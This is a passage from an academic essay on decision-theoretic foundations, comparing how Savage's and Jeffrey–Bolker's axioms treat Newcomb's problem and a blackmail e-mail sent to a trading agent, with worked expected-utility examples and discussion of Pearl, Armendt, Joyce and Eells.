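| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

On the left, taking both boxes is better in each column, so P3 requires it. On the right neither act dominates, and the expected payoffs are:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

The agent now takes one box. We can redescribe the researcher's e-mail in the same way. If the researcher predicted the agent correctly, paying means that there is no scandal and refusing means that there is one. If the researcher was wrong, it is the other way round. In millions of dollars:

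| | No scandal | Scandal | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −100 | −250 | −100 | −250 |
| Refuse | 0 | −150 | −150 | 0 |

On the left the agent must refuse. On the right, if it gives "predictor right" a probability of 0.99 after reading the e-mail, it pays:

Pay: 0.99 × (−100) + 0.01 × (−250) = −101.5

Refuse: 0.99 × (−150) + 0.01 × 0 = −148.5

It pays at any probability above 5/6. Using one number for both acts is a simplification, since an e-mail to an agent that refuses is more likely to be a mistake, but the conclusion is the same if the researcher is accurate enough.

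The axioms hold in all four cases. Any ranking of acts by expected utility with fixed probabilities satisfies P1 to P5, provided the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. P6 also holds if we subdivide the two states into infinitely many, for instance by the results of an endless series of fair coin tosses unrelated to the decision. So the axioms exclude the exploit only when combined with the choice of "scandal" and "no scandal" as the states.

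The agent cannot avoid the decision by using finer states that mention both facts. A state such as "the million is in the box and the predictor is right" already implies that the agent takes one box, so taking both boxes would have no outcome in that state. Savage's framework requires every act to have an outcome in every state.

Read strictly, Savage's requirement that states be independent of acts rules out both descriptions of the states in Newcomb's problem. The contents of the box are causally independent of the choice, but the choice is evidence about them. Whether the prediction is correct is probabilistically independent of the choice but causally depends on it, because once the prediction is made, the choice determines whether it was right. Applying the theorem to Newcomb's problem therefore requires giving up either causal or probabilistic independence. CDT keeps causal independence,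 and Lewis's dependency hypotheses are a general way to find states that satisfy it. Keeping probabilistic independence instead gives EDT's verdicts.

An agent could also satisfy the one-box version of Dewey's question by using "right" and "wrong" as the states in Newcomb's problem, and "scandal" and "no scandal" as the states in the e-mail case. But nothing in Savage's theory requires the agent to switch to these states.

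### When the sure-thing principle is sound

Savage illustrated his principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he decides to buy. Richard Jeffrey changed the example to an election for mayor in which the purchase itself would help the Democrat, whom the businessman considers a disaster for the city. Suppose owning the property is worth 1 to him whoever wins, a Democratic mayor is worth −10 to him, and buying raises the Democrat's chances from 40% to 60%. The expected value of buying is 1 − 0.6 × 10 = −5, and that of not buying is −0.4 × 10 = −4, so he should not buy, though he would be glad to own the property whichever candidate won.

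Bradley points out that P2 is compelling in Savage's framework only because acts there are only functions from states to outcomes. If a purchase is just a list of outcomes for each winner, it can't also make one winner more likely. The example shows that such a function describes this purchase badly, but it isn't a counterexample to P2 as a formal axiom.

The mathematician Colin Blyth had found a less obvious failure. Suppose we can bet on the recovery of a randomly chosen treated patient or a randomly chosen untreated one, with these recovery rates:

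| | Mild cases | Severe cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 80% (90 patients) | 10% (10 patients) | 73% |
| Untreated | 90% (10 patients) | 20% (90 patients) | 27% |

If we know that our patient will be a mild case, we should bet on the untreated patient, and the same is true if we know it will be a severe one. If we don't know which it will be, we should bet on the treated patient, because treated patients are mostly mild cases. The figures are illustrative, and Blyth's method works with any data that show such a reversal. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, reports Blyth's recollection that the game worried Savage at first, but that Savage later denied it was a counterexample.

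Pearl argues that it is one, and that the principle needs a condition. He writes do(f) for the agent's actually performing f, as opposed to somebody's merely learning that f has happened. If B is an event, the sure-thing principle applies to acts f and g provided that

P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g))

The condition fails in the mayor example, because buying changes who is likely to win, and in Blyth's game, because choosing the treated group changes the chance of getting a mild case. When it holds, the two acts' expected utilities are averages with the same weights, so an act that is better given B and given not-B must be better overall.

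The condition holds for the scandal, which the payment can't influence, so under Pearl's version of the principle the agent should refuse. The condition also excludes "predictor right" as a state in most cases. For example, if the probability that the predictor predicted one box is 0.7, the prediction has a 0.7 probability of being right if the agent takes one box and 0.3 if it takes both.

Jeffrey had proposed a stricter limit, that the principle should apply only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts in the ordinary sense. Pearl calls this overkill because it would forbid using the principle in medical studies where certain kinds of people are more likely to seek treatment, even though the treatment doesn't change what kind of people they are. An evidentialist can agree about the studies, since a patient who already knows what kind of person she is learns nothing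 more about it from her choice. The evidentialist can still insist on Jeffrey's limit in Newcomb's problem. Pearl's derivation assumes that the weights in expected utility should be probabilities of the form P(B | do(f)), which one-boxers deny.

Pearl's principle is a good answer to the two-box version of Dewey's question for somebody who accepts those weights. But it differs in kind from Savage's axioms, which mention only preferences, because we can't apply it without already knowing what the agent believes about causes.

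### Ranking impossible acts

Savage's theory also requires a lot of the agent, beginning with P3. Someone who prefers £100 to a case of wine may violate this axiom by preferring the wine if inflation is very high. The natural remedy is to describe the outcome more fully, as "£100 while inflation is low". But the agent must rank every function from states to outcomes, including ones that assign "£100 while inflation is low" to a state in which inflation is high.

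The trading agent has the same difficulty if it cares about the scandal for reasons other than money. Its outcomes must then include whether there is a scandal, so it has to rank an act that results in "no scandal" in the state where there is one.

Robert Aumann put this objection to Savage in a 1971 letter. Savage answered that such acts are like "construction lines in geometry", and that an agent can say whether an act would be attractive even if the act is unavailable. He also suggested that an outcome is ultimately an experience, whose value would not depend on the state of the world. Bradley finds neither answer convincing. He would usually rather be amused than sad, but not if a close friend has just died. One outcome of a life insurance policy is "payment received and policyholder dead", which no act can produce in a state where the policyholder is alive.

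Jeffrey thought that many of Savage's acts contradict what the agent believes about causes. For example, a traveller can take a bus that will arrive early in light traffic and late in heavy traffic, but cannot take one that does the reverse. Jeffrey therefore limited acts to propositions that the agent can make true. This view of acts is more realistic, but it no longer treats an act as a function on states with fixed probabilities. Performing an act can then change those probabilities, so paying the researcher can again count as a reason to expect no scandal.

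### Probabilities that depend on acts

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, quotes Savage's own doubt about whether it is good, or even possible, to insist that "acts are without influence on events". The question also matters to economists who study moral hazard. People with fire insurance, for example, may take less care to prevent fires, and a theory in which probabilities never vary with acts cannot describe their choices directly.

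Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, studies a manager who bets on events that she can influence. She decides whether her own employee gets a promotion. Somebody in another department has a 50% chance of one, which she cannot affect. An observer sees which bets she prefers but does not know that she controls her employee's promotion. The payoffs of four bets, in dollars, are:

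| Bet | Both promoted | Only the other person | Only her employee | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 50 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| g | 0 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| f′ | 50 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| g′ | 0 | 50 | 10 | 100 |

With f she will promote her employee and expect $45. With g she does best to refuse the promotion and expects $40, so she prefers f. With f′ and g′ she does best to refuse the promotion in both cases and expects $50 and $75 respectively, so she prefers g′. The second pair differs from the first only in payoffs that the two bets in each pair share, so her preferences violate P2. Yet they are rational, because she controls the promotion.

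Suppose that yesterday a perfect predictor put a red ball in a drawer if it foresaw that an agent would raise its hand today, and a blue ball otherwise. In the table, "red" now replaces the employee's promotion. An EDT agent will treat raising its hand as a way to get a red ball, so it will rank the four bets exactly as the manager does. P2 excludes this news management, but because the two rankings are identical, it must also exclude the manager's sensible preferences.

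Jacques Drèze was the first to extend expected utility to moral hazard, in 1961. In his framework the prizes are themselves lotteries, and he weakened the axiom that requires agents to be indifferent to whether a lottery takes place before or after the state becomes known. His version lets agents strictly prefer to have the lottery first. The manager has a good reason to prefer this, because once she knows what she stands to win from a promotion, she can decide whether to grant it. Similarly, the EDT agent will want to know which colour pays before it decides about its hand. Drèze's axiom permits both preferences, which the original forbids.

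Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, includes the actions explicitly. An agent may receive an observation x, such as a blood test result, and then chooses an action a, such as a diet, together with a bet b, such as an insurance policy. The policy pays out according to an effect θ, such as a heart attack. Karni's seven axioms include a weaker relative of the sure-thing principle and a requirement that the strength of the agent's preferences for money, given an effect, should not depend on its action or on what it has observed. Under some further conditions on the available bets, an agent satisfies the axioms exactly when it values each combination at

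Σ_θ π(θ | x, a) × u(b(θ), θ) + v(a)

Here v(a) is the direct utility or disutility of the action. The probabilities π vary with the action, and Karni interprets this variation as the agent's beliefs about its influence on the effects.

The axioms don't require that interpretation. Suppose two agents can each spend $100 million. The first would be paying for reforms that reduce the probability of a scandal from 99% to 1%. The second follows EDT, has read the researcher's e-mail, and thinks a scandal is 99% likely if it refuses to pay and 1% likely if it pays. If the agents have the same utilities, they will rank all combinations of actions and bets in the same way, so any axiom about those rankings must permit both payments or forbid both. An axiom can permit one and forbid the other only if it refers to something besides the rankings, such as the agents' causal beliefs.

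An agent can also satisfy Savage's axioms without regarding the states as independent of its acts. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2021) shows that if both probabilities and utilities vary with the act, the variations can cancel out, so that the agent has exactly the same preferences as one whose probabilities and utilities are fixed.

### Beliefs about one's own choice

Another way to secure independence is to restrict what an agent may believe while it deliberates. Spohn proposed that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the agent's own acts, apart from trivial ones such as the probability of an act given itself. Isaac Levi also held that deliberating agents cannot assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between.

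Spohn gives two main arguments against an agent assigning probabilities to its own acts. The first is that these probabilities play no role in its decision, because it chooses the act it likes best, however probable that act is. The second is that bets can't measure them. The odds at which someone will bet on rain show how probable they think rain is. But an agent offered a bet that it will raise its hand can take the bet and raise its hand whenever the prize is worth the trouble, so the odds it accepts are not evidence of its beliefs.

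He accepts that people say things like "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter". He takes this to mean that they are unlikely to be in a situation where shorts would be the best choice. Once they are deciding whether to put the shorts on, the remark is out of place.

A ban on probabilities for acts has consequences for other events. Let H be taking one box and M the presence of the million. If M is more probable given H than given not-H, the ordinary rules of probability imply that

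P(H) = [P(M) − P(M | not-H)] / [P(M | H) − P(M | not-H)]

For example, if M has probability 0.99 given that the agent takes one box, 0.01 given that it takes both, and 0.5 overall, then the agent must assign probability 0.5 to taking one box. An agent that assigns no probability to taking one box must either have no overall probability for M or give M the same probability whatever it does.

Spohn prefers Peter Fishburn's model, which takes the first option. It assigns separate probabilities under each act and no overall probabilities to events that depend on acts. An EDT agent using this model can still give the million a probability of 0.99 under one act and 0.01 under the other, and so can still take one box and pay the researcher. Banning probabilities for acts is therefore not enough to prevent the exploit.

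The second option does prevent it. If Pr(K | A) equals Pr(K) for every upstream factor K, EDT's formula becomes CDT's, so even an EDT agent takes both boxes and refuses to pay the researcher.

Some philosophers directly require agents to treat the acts they are considering as evidentially independent of the past. One possible defence is that a deliberating agent should leave the causes of its own choice out of its model of the world. The choice can then be evidence about its effects, but not about anything that happened before it.

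Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* discusses the argument for the requirement that Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, considers the best. A gambling addict knows that she has often given in to temptation. Her history is evidence that she will gamble tonight, but not a reason to gamble. According to the argument, "What will I do?" and "What should I do?" are the same question while she deliberates, so her history should not bear on either. Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express a prediction or an intention, and that only the intention should be insensitive to her history.

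Schwarz rejects the argument for a simpler reason. When the addict begins to deliberate, her past behaviour can reasonably affect what she expects to do, which is different from what she thinks she should do. Even at the end of deliberation, the two can differ if she doubts her own rationality. He adds that the example misses the point, since Newcomb's problem requires only a connection between hypotheses. The hypothesis that a reliable predictor foresaw one box makes it likely that the agent will take one box, without giving the agent any reason to do so. Schwarz concludes that the requirement is implausible and unmotivated.

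One reply to Spohn's argument about bets comes from his own paper, where he maintains that probabilities are theoretical notions that can be meaningful even if nobody can define them in terms of observed preferences. If so, an agent may have beliefs about its own acts even if bets fail to reveal them. A ban would also be awkward for game theory, which often assumes that players know they are rational and can work out the rational solution of a game. Such players can predict their own choices.

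The requirement also conflicts with how the problems are described. Suppose an agent gives the million a probability of p whatever it does. The prediction is then right with probability p if the agent takes one box and 1 − p if it takes both. These probabilities add up to 1, so the agent cannot believe that the predictor is 99% reliable for both choices. To keep its money, the trading agent would also have to ignore its knowledge that the researcher has its source code. This counts against the reply that the predictor's record is evidence for onlookers, which the agent should set aside while it deliberates.

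## The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms and the one that two-boxers break

Savage separated acts from states and then had to require that they be independent. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey gave up the separation. Skyrms, in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), traces Jeffrey's system to his wish to deal, without causal concepts, with states that are not independent of acts.

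### Everything the agent ranks is a proposition

In Jeffrey's theory, "I pay", "there is a scandal" and "I lose $100 million" are all propositions, and the agent ranks them along with every proposition formed from them using "and", "or" and "not". It prefers A to B if it would rather learn that A is true than that B is.

The same thing can be a state for one agent and an outcome for another. Bradley's example is rain, which is a state for a farmer but an outcome for a shaman who knows a rain dance. Savage has two requirements that Jeffrey does not: each act must have a definite outcome in each state, and the value of that outcome must not depend on the state. Bradley finds these hard to satisfy together, because coarser descriptions of the outcomes help with the first and finer descriptions help with the second.

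Jeffrey's agent, unlike Savage's, also doesn't have to rank impossible acts. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) gives the example of a gamble that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, which would require the coin to control the weather. Jeffrey's agent combines prospects only with "or", and when it considers "fine weather or a storm", it keeps its actual beliefs about how likely each is. Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of his theory. The trading agent also no longer has to rank acts that result in "no scandal" in states where there is a scandal, because the ranking excludes contradictions.

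Broome adds that it is hard to find outcomes whose value does not depend on further probabilities. One of Savage's own examples is a refreshing swim with friends. But a swimmer may get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp may drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely these things are. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is always an average over the ways in which it could be true:

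des(swim) = prob(cramp | swim) × des(swim and cramp) + prob(no cramp | swim) × des(swim and no cramp)

More generally, if exactly one of E₁, E₂, … must be true, then

des(A) = Σ_i prob(E_i | A) × des(A and E_i)

When A is an act and the E's are states, the probabilities of the states can vary with the act, so the student deciding whether to study can now safely use passing and failing as her states. But the formula uses conditional probabilities whether the act causes the state, as studying causes her to pass, or is only evidence for it, as paying the researcher is evidence that there is no scandal. Choosing the act with the highest desirability is therefore EDT.

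### The same answer for every set of states

Under Savage's axioms, the choice between one box and two depended on how the agent divided the states. In Jeffrey's theory it does not. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time for either choice, the values are:

| | States: million, no million | States: predictor right, predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 |
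| Both boxes | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 | 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 |

The columns agree because "I take both boxes and the million is there" is the same proposition as "I take both boxes and the predictor is wrong", so redescribing the states only changes the order of the terms. Dividing the states more finely doesn't change the values either. For example, "the million is there and the predictor is right" has probability zero given that the agent takes both boxes, so it adds nothing to the value of that act.

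The e-mail works the same way, and the agent can now use a different probability of a correct prediction for each act. If the researcher misjudges 1% of agents, "the researcher predicted me correctly" has a probability of about 0.28 given that the agent refuses and more than 0.9999 given that it pays. Refusing then costs about $43 million on average, the same figure we got from the probability of a scandal, so the agent refuses. If the researcher is accurate enough, the agent pays, however we label the states.

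Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property partition invariance and thinks every reasonable theory of choice must have it. Savage's formula is sure to be right only when the agent describes outcomes in such detail that the state and the act settle everything it cares about, which nobody does in real decisions.

Joyce is nevertheless a causal decision theorist, and he shows that CDT can be partition invariant too. He replaces prob(E | A) with the probability of E on the supposition that the agent were to perform A. If the million has probability p, it would still have probability p if the agent were to take both boxes, and the prediction would be right with probability 1 − p. The value of taking both boxes is therefore p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000, whether the states are defined by the presence of the million or by the accuracy of the prediction. Partition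 invariance is a good reason to prefer Jeffrey's formula to Savage's, but it is not a reason to pay the researcher.

### The five axioms

Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, takes these axioms from the second edition of Jeffrey's book:

1. The propositions form a complete, atomless Boolean algebra. This means that the agent can combine them with "not" and with "or", even infinitely many at a time, and can split every proposition except the contradiction into more specific ones.
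2. The ranking is continuous. If a chain of ever weaker or ever stronger propositions has a limit that lies between A and B in the ranking, then from some point on the members of the chain lie between A and B as well.
3. The ranking is transitive, and of any two propositions the agent either prefers one or ranks them equally.
4. Averaging: suppose A and B cannot both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, it ranks "A or B" below A and above B. If it ranks A and B equally, it ranks "A or B" equally with them.
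5. Impartiality: suppose A and B cannot both be true and the agent ranks them equally. Suppose also that some C, incompatible with both and not ranked equally with them, makes "A or C" and "B or C" equal in the ranking. Then "A or D" and "B or D" are equal for every D that is incompatible with both A and B.

Suppose a diplomat is about to learn her next posting and prefers Lisbon to Oslo. Under Averaging, the news that it is Lisbon or Oslo is worse for her than the news that it is Lisbon and better than the news that it is Oslo. How close it comes to either depends on how likely she thinks each city is. Broome notes that Averaging is much weaker than the Independence axiom for lotteries, which also covers mixtures with any probabilities.

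Impartiality lets us find those probabilities from the ranking. Suppose the diplomat likes Madrid as much as Lisbon, with desirability 10 for each and 0 for Oslo. If Lisbon has probability 0.3, Madrid 0.1 and Oslo 0.2, then "Lisbon or Oslo" is worth 6 and "Madrid or Oslo" about 3.3. The two disjunctions are worth the same only if Lisbon and Madrid are equally likely, so a tie between them shows that she thinks the two cities equally probable. Impartiality requires her to get the same result if she replaces Oslo with Rome or anything else.

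Broome compares this with Savage's P4, the corresponding axiom for bets. He finds both slightly unsatisfactory because it is hard to explain why the test should reveal probabilities without assuming that the agent averages utilities, which the theorem is supposed to derive.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that if an agent satisfies the axioms, there are functions prob and des that obey Jeffrey's formula and rank propositions as the agent does. Bolker (1967) states and interprets this theorem in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*.

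The axioms rule out propositions with probability zero. If the agent prefers A to B and B has probability zero, then "A or B" is worth as much as A, which contradicts Averaging. Bolker answered that the agent can leave such propositions out.

Leaving out propositions with probability zero has a drastic effect when the predictor is perfect. An agent that trusts the researcher completely gives "I pay and there is a scandal" and "I refuse and there is no scandal" probability zero. Without these, "I pay" is equivalent to "I pay and there is no scandal", and "I refuse" is equivalent to "I refuse and there is a scandal". To rank refusing above paying, the agent would have to rank a loss of $150 million above a loss of $100 million. So a perfect researcher can collect from any agent that prefers smaller losses and chooses by a Jeffrey–Bolker ranking. This result does not depend on Impartiality.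 The same restriction prevents an agent that is certain it will refuse from ranking payment at all. This is awkward for a theory of choice and adds to Levi's objection to probabilities for acts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention as a criticism of Jeffrey.

### What the preferences leave open

If the researcher sometimes makes mistakes, refusing does not by itself break any of the axioms. Averaging requires the agent to rank paying between a loss of $100 million and a loss of $250 million, and refusing between no loss and a loss of $150 million, so the agent can rank refusing above paying. An agent that thinks a scandal is equally likely whether or not it pays will refuse and satisfy all five axioms. The probability function that fits an agent's preferences need not describe its beliefs.

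Even the agent's complete ranking of propositions usually fits many probability functions. Let us set the scale so that a proposition that is bound to be true has desirability 0. If prob and des fit the ranking, then so do

prob′(X) = prob(X) × (1 + c × des(X))

des′(X) = des(X) / (1 + c × des(X))

for any number c that keeps 1 + c × des(X) above zero for every X. (We can also change the unit of desirability.) The product of probability and desirability is the same in both pairs, and Schwarz, in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, remarks that preferences can determine at most these products. He credits the result to Bolker and Kurt Gödel.

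For example, take an agent that has read the e-mail but distrusts it, and gives each combination of act and state a probability of 1/4. Its desirabilities are the results in millions of dollars, plus 125 to bring the average to zero. With c = 0.004 we get a second pair of functions:

| | prob | des | prob′ | des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, no scandal | 0.25 | 25 | 0.275 | 22.7 |
| Pay, scandal | 0.25 | −125 | 0.125 | −250 |
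| Refuse, no scandal | 0.25 | 125 | 0.375 | 83.3 |
| Refuse, scandal | 0.25 | −25 | 0.225 | −27.8 |

Both pairs give the same ranking, with refusing above paying. Under prob, the chance that there is no scandal is 50% whatever the agent does. Under prob′, it is about 69% if the agent pays and 62.5% if it refuses. So the ranking does not determine whether the agent regards payment as evidence about the scandal, and no axiom that mentions only this ranking can require the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts.

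Broome describes an exception in which the agent's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. Only c = 0 is then possible, so the ranking determines the probabilities. Joyce thinks rational preferences are never unbounded in this way. A comment under *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* treats the remaining freedom as a form of imprecision built into the framework.

Joyce prefers to remove the freedom by adding axioms for belief. He thinks it is a mistake to derive all of an agent's beliefs from its preferences, since a Buddhist who has extinguished every desire can still think some events unlikely. His version starts with two rankings, one for preference and one for confidence, and connects them with a stronger form of Impartiality. If the diplomat likes Lisbon and Madrid equally but prefers "Lisbon or Oslo" to "Madrid or Oslo", she must think Lisbon more likely than Madrid. With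 some further conditions, exactly one probability function fits both rankings.

If an agent satisfies Joyce's combined axioms, its desirabilities match the monetary payoffs, and it believes that paying is strong evidence against a scandal, then it must rank paying above refusing. Joyce accepts this because he treats the ranking as part of a theory of rational belief and desire, and uses a different rule for choosing acts.

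### Armendt's windfall

Armendt, who defends CDT, looked for the conflict in preferences alone. He reasoned that if Jeffrey's desirabilities rank one-boxing above two-boxing while a rational agent prefers two-boxing, the agent's preferences must violate one of the axioms. This does not quite follow, because some other probability function might fit those preferences. To rule that out, he needs to look at more of the agent's preferences than its choice between the boxes.

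His example is Newcomb's problem with a reliable but fallible predictor. Let A1 be taking only the opaque box and A2 taking both, and let F1 and F2 be the corresponding forecasts, so the opaque box contains the million if F1 is true. Armendt admits that he can't find a violation with only these propositions and the payoffs, so he adds a proposition P, which says that tomorrow the agent will receive a sum of money unconnected to the choice, the forecast or the payoffs, perhaps by finding it in the street. P is very unlikely, and the sum is chosen to compensate for leaving the transparent box behind, so presumably it is $1,000.

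If the million is in the box, there are four possibilities:

| | No windfall (not-P) | Windfall (P) |
|---|---|---|
| A2 and F1 | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |
| A1 and F1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The argument then has four steps.

1. The agent ranks "A2 and F1 and not-P" equally with "A1 and F1 and P", since it ends up with $1,001,000 in both cases.
2. The first test of Impartiality uses F2, the forecast that leaves the opaque box empty. According to Armendt, a two-boxer will rank "(A2 and F1 and not-P) or F2" equally with "(A1 and F1 and P) or F2".
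3. Impartiality now requires a tie with any other test proposition. Armendt chooses "A1 and F1 and not-P", the bottom left cell of the table. Joining it to "A2 and F1 and not-P" gives the whole left column, which is "F1 and not-P". Joining it to "A1 and F1 and P" gives the whole bottom row, which is "A1 and F1".
4. The agent does not rank these equally. Both include the million, but "F1 and not-P" leaves open that the agent gets an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes, while "A1 and F1" leaves open only that it gets an extra $1,000 from the windfall. The windfall is much less likely, so the agent prefers "F1 and not-P", and Impartiality fails.

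To check the steps with numbers, suppose that the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two, that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that the windfall has probability 0.001. Then "F1 and not-P" is worth $1,000,010 and "A1 and F1" is worth $1,000,001.

Armendt justifies the last step by making P considerably less likely than A2, but the relevant probability is that of A2 given F1. In this example the agent takes both boxes with probability 0.5, but only with probability 0.01 if the predictor has forecast one box. A windfall with probability 0.05 would reverse the agent's preference. The argument still works, because any difference between the two probabilities breaks the tie and Armendt can make P as unlikely as he likes.

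The second step is much more doubtful. Armendt doesn't argue for the tie and writes only that he sees no reason to doubt it, but an EDT agent has one. In the example, "A2 and F1 and not-P" has a probability of about 0.005, and "A1 and F1 and P" has a probability of about 0.0005. When the alternative is an empty box, the more likely piece of good news improves the disjunction more, so the first disjunction is worth about $10,900 and the second about $2,000. The EDT agent therefore doesn't rank them equally, even though its preferences satisfy Impartiality.

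A causal decision theorist could defend the tie by holding the probabilities of the two forecasts fixed at 0.5. If the forecast is F1, each disjunction can be true only through its first part, and the agent gets $1,001,000. If the forecast is F2, the agent gets the same small amount on average under both disjunctions. Each disjunction is then worth about $501,000. But this applies the CDT formula to propositions that are not acts, and CDT is a rule for choosing acts. An agent cannot choose, for example, to make it true that either the opaque box is empty or the agent took both boxes when the opaque box was full and found no money in the street.

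A two-boxer can therefore refuse to extend her preferences in this way. She can rank propositions by how glad she would be to learn them, satisfy all five axioms, and still choose her acts by their effects. Armendt accepts that Jeffrey's theory is correct for what he calls preferences for news. The violation he describes concerns preferences for action, and it arises only if the agent has such preferences about forecasts and windfalls as well as boxes.

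Broome makes a similar distinction between deciding and valuing, using the example of a government considering whether to expand the money supply. The public usually foresees what the government will do. If the public does not expect an expansion, expanding raises employment, and otherwise it causes inflation. Not expanding changes nothing if the public expected that, and causes a depression if the public expected an expansion. Most economists who have studied the problem think that expanding is better whatever the public expects. Yet the news that the government will not expand would be better than the news that it will, because the public would then probably have expected no expansion and there would be no inflation. Broome thinks Jeffrey's theory may be wrong about what the government should do but is right about which news is better.

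### The same test for the e-mail

Armendt explains how to adapt his example to the smoking lesion problem and to a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, and it also adapts easily to XOR blackmail. "No scandal" replaces F1, "scandal" replaces F2, and refusing to pay corresponds to taking both boxes. P becomes an unexpected gift of $100 million, unrelated to the researcher or the scandal.

The agent breaks even if it refuses and there is neither a scandal nor a gift. It also breaks even if it pays, there is no scandal and the gift arrives. It therefore ranks these two propositions equally. If it holds the probability of a scandal fixed, it will also rank them equally after joining each, with "or", to "there is a scandal". Impartiality then requires a tie when the test proposition is "I pay, and there is neither a scandal nor a gift". The agent would have to rank "there is no scandal and no gift"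 equally with "I pay and there is no scandal".

Suppose the researcher misjudges one agent in a thousand, and before the e-mail arrived the agent thought itself equally likely to be a payer or a refuser. Given the e-mail and no scandal, the agent has a 0.001 chance of refusing, so "No scandal and no gift" is worth −$99.9 million. If the gift has a one-in-a-million chance, "I pay and there is no scandal" is worth −$99.9999 million. The tie fails, so refusing for causal reasons breaks Impartiality in the same way as taking both boxes. The objection to Armendt's second step applies here too, since an agent that refuses to pay may have no preferences for action about scandals.

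Impartiality doesn't help an agent that wants to take one box in Newcomb's problem and keep its money after reading the e-mail. Jeffrey's ranking already places one-boxing highest, so the agent could satisfy the axiom in Newcomb's problem but would have to violate it in the e-mail case. Nothing in the two rankings would justify that difference.

### Doing without Impartiality

Dropping Impartiality would not rule out any agent that pays the researcher, because every agent that satisfies all five axioms, including the EDT agent that pays, also satisfies the remaining four. Requiring agents to refuse would take an additional axiom, since removing one can only permit refusal.

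The remaining axioms would also fail to accommodate everything that a causal decision theorist might want to rank. Suppose a friendly predictor, which is right 99% of the time, has put $1,000 in whichever of two closed boxes it predicted the agent would open. The agent thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box. With those even odds held fixed, opening either box is worth $500. Applying the same formula to "I open the left box or the right box" gives $990, because wherever the money is, the agent will probably open that box. Averaging requires the disjunction to be worth the same as each act, so this way of extending CDT beyond acts violates Averaging as well. Armendt had allowed for this when he described the failure of Impartiality as perhaps only one of the violations.

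Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision* (a talk with the same title as Jeffrey's book), asked how much decision theory is possible without Impartiality. In the standard theory, a proposition A has desirability x exactly when x × prob(A) − value(A) = 0, where value(A) is probability times desirability. Bolker showed that Averaging alone gives a more general version. For each level x, there is a function that adds over incompatible propositions, as probabilities do, and increases with x. The desirability of A is the level at which this function is zero for A. Impartiality holds exactly when the function has the form x × prob(A) − value(A).

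Without Impartiality, the weight of a proposition can therefore depend on the level of desirability at which the agent is comparing things. Bolker likened the axiom to the parallel postulate in geometry, whose removal permits new geometries without selecting one. But the freedom gained by dropping Impartiality has nothing to do with causes. An agent could weight scandals differently at high and low levels of desirability and still be unable to distinguish preventing a scandal from getting evidence that there isn't one.

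Armendt hoped his example would help build a foundation for CDT in Jeffrey and Bolker's style, but he did not produce one, and his own axioms for CDT rely on conditional preferences instead. His example also assumes that the agent's choice gives it evidence about the forecast. Some defenders of EDT deny that this holds when the agent knows its own beliefs and desires well enough.

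## The evidentialist defence from self-knowledge

A defender of EDT can answer Dewey without proposing an axiom, by arguing that the trading agent pays only because it knows too little about itself. An agent that knows its own beliefs, desires and reasoning already has any information its act could give it, so paying the researcher would not be good news. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this argument in the early 1980s and defended it again with Elliott Sober in 1986.

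### How self-knowledge removes the news

In the smoking lesion problem, suppose the lesion causes an urge to smoke, and that 90% of people with the urge have the lesion, compared with 10% of people without the urge. To an observer, smoking is evidence of the lesion. But somebody who notices her urge already gives the lesion a probability of 90%. If people who resist the urge have the lesion as often as people who give in, resisting would give her no further evidence about the lesion, so the urge "screens off" the lesion from the act. Philosophers call such a signal a tickle, and this argument the tickle defence.

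Newcomb's problem mentions no urge, but Eells thought that a rational agent always has a substitute. As Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Eells assumed that whatever makes a rational agent's choice predictable must work through its beliefs and desires. Let R be a full description of these. If the agent knows R, then for any state K that the act does not influence,

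Pr(K | A and R) = Pr(K | not-A and R)

Eells called R a metatickle. When the condition holds, EDT's weights are the same as CDT's, so the agent refuses to pay the researcher.

For the same reason, it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Eells welcomed this result, but it means that the defence works only as an answer to the two-box version of Dewey's question, so an evidentialist who wants the million can't use it.

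The effects of partial self-knowledge depend on the sums involved. EDT favours taking one box if doing so raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001. It favours paying the researcher only if paying lowers the probability of a scandal by more than two thirds. An agent whose self-knowledge reduced both differences to 0.5 would therefore take one box and refuse to pay. However, it would refuse only because the researcher has asked for so much, and would pay any sum below $75 million.

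### Thinking until the news runs out

Eells's argument does not explain how an agent comes to know R. Jeffrey, who gave a similar defence, said that the beliefs and desires that matter are the ones the agent has at the end of deliberation. Brian Skyrms modelled this process and found that it need not reach the result Eells and Jeffrey expected.

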